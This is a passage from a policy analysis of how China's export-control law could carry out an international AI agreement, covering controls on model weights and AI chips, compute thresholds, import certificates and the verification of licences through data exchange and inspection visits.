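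China also has less leverage over a model's recipient than over a buyer of magnets. If the Vietnamese factory ignores the rules, MOFCOM can put it on the restricted-party list and cut off its next delivery of dysprosium. A company that already has a model's weights can run them for years without another delivery. Losing access to later versions would hurt it while new models appear every month, but that probably wouldn't stop someone who wants a particular capability once.

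### Why a Catalogue entry may not be enough

The Catalogue, where Beijing proposes to list AI models, has no equivalent of Article 49. Article 49 applies to dual-use items. Its reference to "specific technologies" is followed by "or other dual-use items", which implies that the technologies must be dual-use too. A model listed only in the Catalogue isn't clearly covered, because Akin places the Catalogue's legal basis outside the dual-use regime.

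The Catalogue's test doesn't cover a sale from Munich to Brazil either, because nothing leaves China. In its answers of 16 October, MOFCOM added that products made with the listed technologies are outside the controls. It was describing how narrow the draft is, but a German company could cite that statement to argue that a distilled model is outside the controls too.

Officials could still act against a sale that was arranged in advance. Han Kun observes that regulators increasingly consider whether technical capability has actually moved abroad, not just where the files went. If the Hangzhou developer had known that the German company would pass the weights to the Brazilian one, officials might treat the whole arrangement as an unlicensed export from China. This approach would not work against a recipient that decided only later to pass on the weights.

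So a Catalogue entry could cover the first delivery of the weights. To control later deliveries, MOFCOM would have to put the weights on the dual-use list or under temporary control and then issue an announcement under Article 49. It could also control the weights as "other" items, but it would then have to rely on Article 47 to extend Article 49 to something that isn't dual-use.

### Hong Kong

Because the Dual-Use Regulation treats Hong Kong as outside China, a Hong Kong company that had lawfully received the weights from the mainland would be in the same position as the German company. It would be bound by its end-user promise, but anyone who got the weights from it would be bound only if MOFCOM had used Article 49.

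Announcement 61 would have required a Hong Kong dealer to get MOFCOM's licence to send magnets to Vietnam, because its term for foreign companies includes those in Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Without similar wording in an AI announcement, a developer could send model weights to a Hong Kong customer under an ordinary licence, and only the customer's promises would restrict resale. The same wording would close most of this gap, so treaty partners should ask China to cover Hong Kong expressly.

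### China's objections to other countries' rules

Announcement 61 resembles American rules that China has long condemned as "long-arm jurisdiction". In April 2026 the State Council issued a regulation against such rules, which Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) summarises. It covers foreign measures that break international law and harm the interests of China, its citizens or its companies. Once officials have publicly identified such a measure, nobody may carry it out or help to do so without permission, and Chinese companies that suffer losses can sue. MOFCOM then issued a first blocking order against US sanctions, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

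The regulation leaves room for jurisdiction abroad. Under Article 4, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"*, China claims such jurisdiction over any act with an "appropriate connection" to the country. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a commentary by two other Global Law Office lawyers, calls this the first time China has expressly affirmed such a power. Under Article 6, officials judging a foreign measure must also consider whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the foreign state.

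China's rules would have trouble passing the test it applies to foreign ones. If Washington required a licence for a Chinese motor because American content made up 0.1% of its value, Chinese officials would surely call the connection inadequate. Yang and Tong explain that Beijing considers its own rules legitimate because they protect national security and respond to foreign abuses. That defence might justify a countermeasure against the United States, but it is weaker when the rules apply to a factory in Vietnam, whose government has done nothing to China.

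Ma (2024), in *反思出口管制法域外适用* (Chinese Review of International Law), accepts that export controls must apply abroad to some extent to be effective, but counts jurisdiction based on an item's origin among the most disputed kinds. Ma argues that the lack of a rule against such jurisdiction doesn't justify it, and that a state must show that each claim fits a recognised basis.

An AI rule would be easier to defend than the rare-earth one, at least for weights that the recipient passes on unchanged, because the whole item is Chinese and the first recipient agreed to the condition. The case for fine-tuned models is nearly as strong. Distilled models have a much weaker connection to China, which would be claiming authority over a foreign company's own product because of how the company trained it.

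### Dividing jurisdiction by agreement

Chinese and American rules could also conflict. Suppose the German company merges the Chinese model with an American one, and the United States forbids the sale to Brazil while China approves it. If the Brazilian customer is a subsidiary of a Chinese company, and China has identified the American rule as improper, the German company could be sued in China for obeying that rule. Article 4 of the 2026 regulation allows governments to settle such conflicts through treaties, diplomatic channels or consultations between the responsible authorities. The following invented article would settle them for covered models, meaning those that reach a listed score on the shared tests.

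> (1) When anyone transfers a covered model out of a Party's territory, only that Party may require them to get a licence. (2) Before a Party licenses the transfer of a model derived from another Party's covered model, it shall ask for the other Party's consent. A Party that does not answer within 20 days is taken to have consented. (3) When anyone transfers a model derived from a Party's covered model out of a state that is not a Party, each Party from whose covered models it derives may require them to get a licence. (4) A model derives from another if its developer started from the other model's weights or trained it mainly on the other model's answers. (5) No Party shall penalise anyone for obeying a decision under this Article. (6) For this Article, China's territory includes Hong Kong and Macao.

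If Germany were a party, the German company would apply to its own government, which would ask the Chinese government for approval. The company would deal only with the German government, which has inspectors and courts that can act against it. China would keep the say over onward transfers that the transfer clause gives it, but its authority would rest on Germany's consent rather than on a claim over a company in Munich. However, China and the United States, whose models most others build on, would gain a veto over some German exports. German developers would resent that, and negotiators might have to limit the grounds for refusal.

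Chinese officials could carry out most of this under existing law. MOFCOM could issue an announcement under Article 49 and exempt transfers that another party had licensed, much as it exempted emergency medical and disaster relief from the licence requirement in Announcement 61. Carrying out paragraph 5 would not require amending the 2026 regulation, because officials may choose not to identify a foreign measure as improper, as the CTILS commentary notes. Paragraph 6 would be harder to carry out. MOFCOM's announcement could bind Hong Kong companies, but Beijing would have to decide whether MOFCOM or the Hong Kong government would license transfers out of the city and enforce controls on them, as paragraph 1 requires.

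Paragraph 3 leaves the old conflict in place for states outside the agreement. A company in such a state could need licences from both Beijing and Washington for a merged model, and its own government would have no say in the matter.

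## What export controls can and cannot do for limits on computing power

Licences and rules on onward transfer can cover a chip shipped from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur and then to a third country. But export controls can carry out only part of the compute clause, because the clause also limits what companies in China do with chips that never leave the country.

| Part of the commitment | Does Chinese export control reach it? | What exists in December 2026 |
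|---|---|---|
| Sales of AI chips abroad | Yes, if MOFCOM puts the chips on the dual-use list | The October draft leaves finished chips out |
| Know-how for chip design and large clusters | Yes | Draft Catalogue entries that would require a licence |
| Chinese-run data centres abroad | Partly, through conditions on what China sends them | A promise of automatic licences |
| Imported chips | Indirectly, through certificates that MOFCOM issues to importers | Articles 37 and 42 of the Dual-Use Regulation |
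| Training runs inside China | No | Nothing in either system |

### A draft agreement with compute limits

No government has proposed a treaty text on computing power, but researchers have. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop companies from building AI far smarter than humans. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its technical body's decisions. The text is useful here because it gives specific numbers, although Scher and colleagues call them guesses and concede that the political will is missing.

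| Term in the draft agreement | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Bans larger training runs |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | Bans larger runs that train an existing model further |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Requires a report and approval before larger runs |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Requires the owner to keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility |

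An H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100 accelerator, which the draft sets at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two other proposals with similar figures, which would reserve models trained with more than 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP for a joint international laboratory.

These limits are much lower than the compute clause's 10^26 FLOP. The largest Chinese runs already use about twenty times the Strict Threshold, so China would have to stop work its companies do now, which the compute clause would not require.

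Most of the draft agreement isn't about exports. Article IV caps training, Article V gathers chips into declared facilities, and Article VII provides for checks on how owners use those chips. Only Article VI, on making and selling chips, and a duty in Article V to announce chip transfers 14 days in advance resemble export control.

### From training runs to numbers of chips

A licensing official sees chips but not training runs, so a limit on training runs has to be converted into a limit on hardware. A company with 10,000 accelerators, each rated at 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 3.5 × 10^18 operations a second if the chips averaged 35% of their rated speed because they spend time waiting for data and for one another.

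- 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^18 operations a second
- 10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^18) ≈ 2.86 × 10^7 seconds, or about 331 days

Huawei rates its Ascend 910C, which Chinese companies use in large clusters, at about 8 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second. The results below assume the same 35%.

| Cluster | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips rated at 10^15 | 331 days | 3.3 days |
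| 10,000 Ascend 910C | 413 days | 4.1 days |
| 100,000 Ascend 910C | 41 days | 10 hours |

A hardware threshold would have to be about 9 × 10^18 rated operations a second to keep a customer from reaching 10^26 FLOP within a year. That is roughly 9,100 of the first kind of chip or 11,300 of the Ascend 910C, so the compute clause's figure of 10,000 chips is about right, but only under these assumptions.

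Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 runs about twice as fast as in 16-bit. At 35% utilisation and in 16-bit arithmetic, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take almost six years.

With the faster assumptions, a cluster rated at about 3.2 × 10^18 16-bit operations a second, or 3,200 chips at 10^15 each, could reach 10^26 FLOP in a year. A cautious threshold would therefore be about a third of the one in the compute clause. It should also be based on total speed rather than the number of chips, because a developer needs half as many chips if each is twice as fast.

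### Chips sold abroad

Finished accelerators would fit on the dual-use list, which already has a section for computers. China has required licences for some high-performance computers since 2015. But limits on such machines are usually based on their speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need. AI accelerators get most of their speed from 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, so a rack of them can fall below an older limit of this kind. An entry written for an AI agreement would have to specify the precision at which speed is measured.

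The October draft doesn't fill this gap, because it leaves out products made with the listed technologies. Under the Catalogue, a company would need a licence to send the design of an advanced AI chip abroad, but not to sell 20,000 of the finished chips to one customer.

MOFCOM could easily add an entry for chips. MOFCOM and the customs administration reissue a licensing catalogue for dual-use items every year, and they published the *2026年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025) one day before it took effect. That edition added about 70 items, according to China Briefing's *Dual-Use Items and Technology Import/Export License Management Catalogue* (2026). Once chips were listed, the usual end-user promises would apply, and MOFCOM could extend the control to resale abroad, as it did for magnets.

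The draft agreement would presume approval for chip sales between its members and refusal for sales to anyone else. MOFCOM could announce the same policy in a notice, as it has for Japanese military users. The rule for chipmaking equipment would be harder to carry out, because Chinese law has no procedure for asking another government's permission. Under Article VI, China and the United States would decide by consensus, so China could sell such equipment to another member only if the United States agreed.

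Beijing would give up little by controlling chip exports now, because Chinese buyers want more chips than Chinese companies can make. Pan Helin, an economist on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, expects domestic AI servers to be in short supply until 2030, according to *中国拟有序部署十万卡级智算集群 加大国产晶片适配力度* (2026) in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Beijing would give up more as output grew because, UDN reports, China also wants to supply computing power to the rest of the world.

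### Know-how for chips and clusters

The October draft does more to control know-how. According to Global Times, its chip entries cover the design of 2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional AI chips and of 3-dimensional flash memory. A 2.5-dimensional chip places several pieces of silicon side by side on a shared connecting layer, while a 3-dimensional chip stacks them. Both methods let a designer combine more computing and memory than one piece of silicon can hold, which matters especially to companies that can't buy the most advanced manufacturing.

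The cluster entries apply to groups of more than 10,000 accelerators that meet further technical thresholds. Akin lists four kinds of technology:

- fast connections between chips or between the machines that hold them;
- fault tolerance, which keeps a training run going when some chips fail;
- scheduling of the traffic between chips;
- scheduling of work across different kinds of chips.

The figure of 10,000 accelerators determines which know-how needs a licence before it leaves China, but does not limit how much computing power anyone may build. A company in Shanghai may build a cluster of 100,000 accelerators without telling MOFCOM, and so may a foreign company that already has the know-how.

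The entry's threshold also makes it a weak control on foreign training runs. Know-how for a cluster of 9,000 accelerators can be exported freely, and 9,000 chips rated at 10^15 FLOP per second would reach 10^26 FLOP in 367 days at 35% utilisation. Chips twice as fast would take half that time. The exclusion for published technology weakens the entry further, because companies and universities publish a good deal about how they run large clusters.

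The draft would also give an automatic licence to Chinese designers who send a chip design to a factory abroad for manufacture. MOFCOM would learn of the order but wouldn't examine where the finished chips were going. Under the draft agreement, by contrast, inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

Scher and colleagues would restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a factory keeps producing new ones. None of the draft's AI entries covers chipmaking equipment. This fits ChinaTalk's view that the ministries mainly wanted to protect Chinese designs.

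### Chinese data centres abroad

The draft's automatic licences would also cover know-how that Chinese companies send to computing centres they build and run overseas. A developer that wanted to avoid a limit on training in China could then easily move its training runs abroad.

Suppose the Hangzhou developer builds a centre in Malaysia with 20,000 accelerators, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, and trains a model there using 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 165 days. The compute clause forbids unlicensed runs only in a Party's territory, so if Malaysia hasn't joined, the run is lawful. The Export Control Law's nationality rule doesn't cover the run either, because a company that trains a model for itself supplies nothing to a foreigner.

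The chips are the better point of control. If they were on the dual-use list and came from China, the Malaysian subsidiary would have to state what it would use them for, and it couldn't change that use without MOFCOM's permission. MOFCOM could refuse any application whose stated use didn't rule out training above the limit. Oddly, MOFCOM would then have more power over a training run in Malaysia than over the same run in Hangzhou.

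This method fails if the company buys or rents its chips abroad. The United States has started to address that case, as the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) explains. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers may need an American licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit equals about 758 H100s.

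At 35% utilisation, 758 H100s would need about 12 years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 44 days to reach 10^24. The rule is therefore strict enough for the compute clause but far too loose for the draft agreement. It also covers customers in third countries who train models on behalf of a Chinese company. According to AnJie Broad, it is still unclear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together.

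The American rule applies to chips that American export law covers. It is less of a constraint on a Chinese company that fills a data centre abroad with Chinese chips, and China's draft would make such a centre easier to build. If the two governments agreed on a compute limit, China would have to withdraw the automatic licence for centres above an agreed size.

### Certificates for imported chips

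Foreign chips still matter a great deal in China. In the first half of 2025, Nvidia had 62% of the Chinese market for servers with accelerators and domestic chips had 35%, according to IDC figures cited by UDN. In January 2026, the United States allowed some sales of more powerful chips to China. The chips include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and licensing is strict and case by case, according to Tom's Hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) thought that applying the rule faithfully would block most or all of these sales.

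Two articles of the Dual-Use Regulation deal with imports. Under Article 37, in CSET's translation, MOFCOM may issue a document to a foreign government stating who in China will use an imported item and for what. The Chinese importer or end user applies for the document and must keep the promises it makes to get it and accept MOFCOM's inspections. The United States has long asked for such Chinese statements with some license applications.

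A compute agreement could use this procedure as follows.

1. The exporting government refuses to license large chip sales to China without a certificate from MOFCOM.
2. The Chinese buyer promises MOFCOM not to use the chips in an unlicensed training run above the limit, and not to sell or lend them to anyone who would.
3. MOFCOM issues the certificate, and the chips are shipped.
4. MOFCOM inspects the buyer and punishes a breach under Article 42.

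The buyer's promise covers what it does inside China after the chips arrive. This promise is the only part of the export-control system that could restrict a domestic training run, and MOFCOM could use it without a new law.

The promise should cover any training run that uses certified chips, even if it also uses other chips. Otherwise a company could run 5,000 certified chips together with 5,000 domestic ones and argue that the certified chips alone stayed under the limit. The promise should also require cloud companies to police their customers, since the company that imports the chips is often not the one that trains the model.

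The penalties in Article 42 are weak for enforcing limits on computing power. If the illegal business brought in more than RMB 500,000, the fine is three to five times that revenue. If it brought in less, or nothing, the fine is RMB 300,000 to RMB 3 million. A training run earns nothing by itself, so the lower range would probably apply. Even Chinese chips for running models cost RMB 30,000 to 200,000 each, according to UDN's *陸AI晶片出貨大爆發 華為、百度領軍 逾九家數量超過1萬顆*, so 10,000 of them cost at least RMB 300 million. A fine of RMB 3 million would be at most 1% of that.

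MOFCOM can also refuse to issue certificates to an offender for five years. That would hurt a company that depends on imported chips, provided foreign governments required the certificate and MOFCOM rejected applications from the company's affiliates. It would matter much less to a company that could switch to domestic chips.

The certificate also leaves out many chips. It doesn't bind anyone who bought chips before the agreement, smuggled them, or got them from a country that didn't ask for a certificate, and it doesn't cover any chips made in China.

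### Training runs inside China

MOFCOM can't limit domestic training runs with a temporary control or the residual category of "other" items, because both only determine which items need a licence for export, and a domestic training run isn't an export. A cap on these runs needs a basis in other law.

Chinese commentators have made the same point to reassure companies. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, explained in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that the October rules regulate the export of technology, not the technology itself.

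China's other AI rules don't fill the gap either. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in China and exempt development work that doesn't lead to such a service. To carry out the compute clause, the legislature or the State Council would have to give an agency the power to license training runs before they start, demand records from data centres and stop unlicensed runs. The agency would probably not be MOFCOM, whose experience is in trade.

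The lower the limit, the more intrusive this law would have to be. At 10^26 FLOP, officials would watch a few companies, each running a very large cluster for months. The draft agreement would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, which 10,000 chips rated at 10^15 FLOP per second would reach in eight hours. To enforce that limit, officials would have to watch ordinary work on thousands of machines.

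### Whether control of hardware would be enough

China might not need a law on training runs if governments controlled the supply of chips. Large runs need many thousands of accelerators, and few companies can make the parts. Scher and colleagues point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, one Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators need. By controlling those products, governments could limit training everywhere without inspecting individual runs.

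The reply has some support, since a shortage of computing power already holds Chinese developers back. Memory is still a weak point. Geopolitical Monitor describes moving from ordinary memory chips to high-bandwidth memory of acceptable quality as the harder step for Chinese manufacturers.

China's export control law governs what leaves the country, but foreign governments have limited Chinese developers by controlling the hardware that enters it. The law could limit training in countries that buy Chinese chips, and through certificates it could help foreign governments control sales to China. It does not cover chips that Chinese companies make and sell in China.

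Chinese companies supply more AI chips every year. By January 2026, at least nine had shipments or orders of more than 10,000 chips, and customers had used Huawei's and Baidu's chips for some training, UDN reported. Developers find it slow and difficult to adapt models to these chips. But in August 2026 China's state broadcaster announced that a cluster of 100,000 entirely domestic accelerators had started operating in Zhengzhou, according to Lianhe Zaobao. If its chips were as fast as the Ascend 910C, a training run using all of them at 35% utilisation would reach 10^26 FLOP in 41 days.

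National totals lead to the same conclusion. The industry ministry wants to raise China's AI computing capacity from 1,590 × 10^18 operations a second in 2025 to 9,800 × 10^18 in 2030. At 35% utilisation, the 2025 capacity could perform 10^26 operations in about 50 hours. No company controls close to all of it, and much of it runs existing models. But a hardware limit tight enough to make a run of that size impossible would also take away the chips that banks, hospitals and online services depend on.

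So controlling hardware gains time, but less each year. Beijing is also trying to shorten that time. UDN reports that officials have been requiring chipmakers to show that at least half the equipment in new plants is Chinese. The control would last longer if China agreed to let others count the chips its factories produce, as the draft agreement proposes, but that would again be a rule on domestic production rather than exports.

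### Splitting the compute clause

Negotiators could make the clause easier to carry out by dividing its duties according to the laws needed to implement them. Both the original clause and the wording below are invented.

> (1) A Party shall require a licence for any export of AI chips that brings one end user's total from that Party to 3 × 10^18 or more 16-bit operations a second. A data centre that one of the Party's own companies runs abroad is an end user.
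> (2) Each such licence, and each end-user certificate for imported chips, shall forbid the use of the chips in any training run of 10^26 or more floating-point operations that no Party has licensed.
> (3) Before this Agreement enters into force, each Party shall adopt a law that forbids anyone to begin a run of that size in its territory without a licence.

MOFCOM could carry out paragraph 1 by adding chips to the dual-use list. The limit equals 3,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, or 3,750 Ascend 910C chips. Because the total includes earlier purchases, a customer couldn't avoid a licence by ordering 2,999 chips at a time. MOFCOM would need reports of smaller sales to keep count. A customer could still buy just under the limit from both China and the United States unless the two governments compared their records.

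MOFCOM could carry out paragraph 2 through the end user's promise for exports and the importer's promise for imports. Paragraph 3 covers the most important runs, those by Chinese developers using Chinese chips in China. MOFCOM can't carry out paragraph 3 by announcement, so the wording requires the law to exist before the other promises take effect.

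## Showing other governments that the controls are applied

Even if MOFCOM adopted every rule proposed so far for weights and chips, other governments would still have to take its word that officials applied them. Suppose Germany has joined an AI agreement with China, and MOFCOM has licensed the Hangzhou developer to deliver its model to the German hospital. The German government would want to see the rule, the licences MOFCOM had granted and refused, a record of who had received models and why, and the results of on-site checks.

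At present, another government could easily see only the rule, not how it is applied. Neither the Export Control Law nor the Dual-Use Regulation requires MOFCOM to publish how many licences it grants or refuses, and it isn't clear that the ministry issues regular totals. It does post some exporters' questions online, with its replies. A Reuters review, published in The Business Times as *As Trump reins in China tech curbs*, counted 43 such posts on export controls from 2019 to 2024 and 135 in 2025. The replies were vague and never confirmed whether a particular product needed a licence. Most questions probably never appear online, since companies can also ask provincial and city offices in private.

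### What Chinese companies may tell or show foreigners

The developer can't simply give Berlin the missing evidence. Article 32 of the Export Control Law, in the National People's Congress text, bars organisations and individuals in China from sending export-control information abroad if doing so could endanger national security and interests. The article doesn't define such information or specify who judges the danger. A copy of a licence, a customer's name or a model's test score might count, so a cautious company would ask MOFCOM before replying to Berlin.

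Under Article 38 of the Dual-Use Regulation, in CSET's translation, Chinese citizens and companies must immediately report any foreign government's request for a visit or inspection related to export controls. They may not accept such a request, or promise to, without MOFCOM's consent. Under Article 43, a company that breaks this rule gets a warning and a fine of up to RMB 500,000. In serious cases the fine is RMB 500,000 to RMB 3 million (about $440,000), and in the worst cases officials suspend the company's business.

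The duty applies to Chinese citizens and companies wherever they are. A Malaysian subsidiary that runs a data centre for a Chinese developer is probably outside Article 38, because it is a Malaysian company. But on a literal reading, a manager there who is a Chinese citizen would need MOFCOM's consent before showing Malaysian export-control officials around the data centre.

Both texts also allow cooperation. Article 38 sets no limits on when MOFCOM may consent, so the ministry could approve in advance every visit under an agreement. The first paragraph of Article 32 directs export-control departments to cooperate with other countries and international organisations, either under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Article 7 of the regulation similarly directs MOFCOM to cooperate on dual-use items. Since reciprocity is enough, officials could share information under a non-binding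 declaration, provided the other side did the same.

These articles may not cover a model that appears only in the Catalogue. A developer would be unwise to treat that gap as permission to receive foreign inspectors, and MOFCOM would need another legal basis for cooperation. Putting the weights on the dual-use list would settle both whether the developer needs permission and what legal basis MOFCOM has.

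### American visits since 2004

China has two decades of experience with foreign export-control inspectors, because the United States checks what Chinese buyers do with American goods. American officials may visit a buyer before licensing an export, to confirm that the buyer is genuine, or afterwards, to check that the goods are where they should be. According to the US Congress's audit office (GAO 2008), China restricted the number and scope of the second type of visit until 2004.

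In April 2004 a Chinese vice minister of commerce and an American under secretary exchanged letters containing an understanding on visits, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs dual-use export controls. An American fact sheet, *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), describes the understanding as a set of procedures and a way to discuss other problems as they arose. A GAO summary refers to the agreement as classified, so its full terms aren't public, and other governments can't copy it or judge whether both sides kept to it.

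The understanding worked well at first. It allowed more than 20 high-priority inspections, Odessey (2004) reported in *Export Controls Aimed at China Facing Administration Opposition*. By October, American teams were meeting no resistance and had found no diverted goods, according to the Washington File's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). Under Secretary Kenneth Juster explained that the United States could license exports more flexibly to countries that gave it access. China was thus allowing inspections in return for technology that its companies wanted.

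One weakness was that, according to GAO, the procedures allowed a visit only if the Chinese buyer had an end-user statement from MOFCOM. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), American exporters had to obtain these statements only for licensed goods, and in most cases only above $50,000. An AI agreement with a similar threshold would exempt any model that its developer gave away.

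The two governments also disagreed about new kinds of visit. In June 2007 Washington began to let approved Chinese companies receive some goods without individual licences if they agreed to on-site reviews. That October, MOFCOM barred Chinese organisations from hosting foreign governments for export-control interviews or investigations without its permission, 17 years before Article 38 imposed the same requirement. It also asked Washington to approve no more companies until the two sides had settled the terms. They reached agreement in January 2009, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Announces Full Implementation of the Validated End-User Program for China* (2009). The US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China* reported that the programme had nearly collapsed by then.

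MOFCOM could also limit a visit after agreeing to it. A former US Commerce official told the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily (2022) that in her time the ministry routinely restricted checks and sometimes allowed only half a day. By October 2022, China had allowed no checks for over two years, according to Kevin Kurland, a BIS official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

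That month BIS set a deadline of 60 days from a request to complete a check. HSF Kramer's *BIS Implements Sweeping New Export Controls Targeting China* (2022) explains that a company that missed it would go on the Unverified List, which brings extra restrictions. If BIS still couldn't make the check, it would start the process of adding the company to the Entity List, which cuts a company off from much American technology. At the same time, BIS put 31 Chinese parties on the Unverified List and removed nine that it had verified (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

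BIS completed more than 130 checks in China over the following year. The threat seems to have worked, although China also lifted its pandemic restrictions that winter, which would have made visits easier anyway. The figures below, from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), cover only visits after shipment, for mainland China and Hong Kong together.

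| US fiscal year (October to September) | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Exports that BIS selected for a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |

If Kurland was right, BIS must have made the 2021 and 2022 visits in Hong Kong, or selected them but been unable to carry them out. In 2024 BIS selected about one export in 10,000 for a visit, though the totals include ordinary goods that need no licence.

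The United States also made poor use of the access it had. Of the 642 visits that BIS selected over the five years, 99 were still open in its records at the time of the audit. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, which concerned goods worth $1.75 million. In 13 other cases, it had failed to add Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results to its internal watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors.

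The threat behind the 2022 deadline has since weakened. According to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), BIS added companies to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none between October 2025 and 26 June 2026. The audit's figures end before that change.

### Reports to the United Nations

China also reports on its export controls to the United Nations. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every member state to maintain effective export controls against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. States report to a committee of the Council on how they carry out the resolution, and China sent its first report that year.

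These reports are a useful precedent for explaining national rules to an international body. However, governments write the reports themselves and mostly describe their laws, control lists and penalties. The committee's experts put the information in a table for each country, but they don't inspect exporters. From a similar report on AI, Germany would learn that China had a licensing rule for model weights, but nothing about the hospital's licence.

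### The Chinese objection to visits

Beijing has good reasons to dislike American-style visits. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* (2022) points out that BIS escalates restrictions on a company that misses a check even if the company's own government caused the delay. A Chinese company breaks Chinese law if it lets American officials in without MOFCOM's consent, but if it waits and MOFCOM takes more than 60 days to answer, BIS puts it on a trade restriction list.

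Chinese officials could also see a visit as one step in a sanctions case. The memory-chip maker YMTC was among the 31 parties that BIS listed in October 2022. Export Compliance Daily reported that, by then, American lawmakers had spent months urging BIS to put it on the Entity List.

Inspections could also expose trade secrets. GAO noted that American officials could check a company's customer lists during on-site reviews under the 2007 programme. An inspector checking whether model weights had left an AI laboratory would need to see its access logs, and might also see how the company designs and trains its models. An inspector who counted accelerators in a Chinese data centre would learn which American chips the company had obtained despite US controls. The US government could use that information against the company or its suppliers.

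The United States replies that an official who can't visit a buyer can't tell an honest company from a front. If a blocked visit had no consequences, governments would have little reason to allow visits. MOFCOM's watchlist works similarly, but its effects are milder than those of the Entity List, which can cut off much of a company's supply.

The objection is strongest against the link between visits and sanctions, and an AI agreement doesn't need that link. The parties could promise not to use anything they learned on a visit for their own sanctions or trade restrictions. They could also treat a refused visit as a dispute between governments rather than as evidence against the company. The United States would give up some leverage and might have to overlook chip smuggling that its inspectors had seen.

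### Three levels of proof

Negotiators could start with the least intrusive evidence and add more as the parties gained confidence.

| Level | What it would reveal | Cheating it would miss | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules and totals | That a rule exists and MOFCOM grants and refuses licences under it | Licences for the wrong recipients; unlicensed transfers of weights | MOFCOM could begin without changing any article |
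| Confidential exchange of licence and registration data | Each recipient, use and licence condition | Transfers that nobody reported; false statements about recipients outside the agreement | Article 32 of the law and Article 7 of the regulation; another basis for Catalogue data |
| Agreed visits | Whether records, logs and chips match the licences | Copies of weights that left no record | MOFCOM's consent under Article 38; a new law for domestic training runs |

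Twice a year, MOFCOM would publish the number of licences it had granted and refused for each kind of item and destination. For chips, it would also publish the total computing power. Other governments could compare these figures with their own import records. If MOFCOM reported licences to export 4,000 accelerators to Malaysia, but Malaysian customs had recorded 15,000 arriving from China, Beijing would have to explain the difference. Model weights don't pass through customs, so officials could publish false totals for them with little risk.

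Totals could also reveal more than MOFCOM intended. If only three Chinese developers had models that needed licences, a table by country might show competitors who was selling to whom. MOFCOM could group countries by region, but this would make comparisons harder.

MOFCOM would confidentially send the other parties a record of each licence and refusal within 30 days, the deadline in the compute clause. Officials already collect much of this information through the registration form for AI exports, which also has a field for a secrecy grade, according to ChinaTalk. If a record named a German hospital as the recipient, the German government could send its own inspectors there without MOFCOM's consent, because the hospital is a German organisation in Germany.

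Each record could include a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code calculated from the whole file. The code reveals nothing useful about the model, but it changes if even one number in the file changes. If the developer slightly altered a few numbers in each customer's copy, every copy would have its own code, and an identical file found elsewhere could be traced to the customer whose copy leaked. A thief could prevent a match by altering the file again, and officials would then have to compare the weights themselves.

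Records of refusals matter because a buyer MOFCOM turns away may try a developer in another country. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, already tell one another about refusals, but China isn't a member. GAO noted that the arrangement has no rule to stop one member from selling what another has refused, so an AI agreement would need one.

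Article 29 of the Export Control Law requires officials to keep secret any trade secrets they learn in investigations, which conflicts with exchanging case information with other governments. MOFCOM could reduce the conflict by having exporters consent to the exchange when they apply for a licence. For registrations under the Catalogue, the international agreement itself or a new Chinese rule would have to authorise the exchange. The secrecy grade on the form might also stop MOFCOM from sharing some of the most sensitive cases.

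An exchange would still not reveal that a developer had secretly copied its weights to a foreign partner. But if a model that had reached a listed score on the shared tests was found in use abroad without a licence, Germany could ask China about that specific case.

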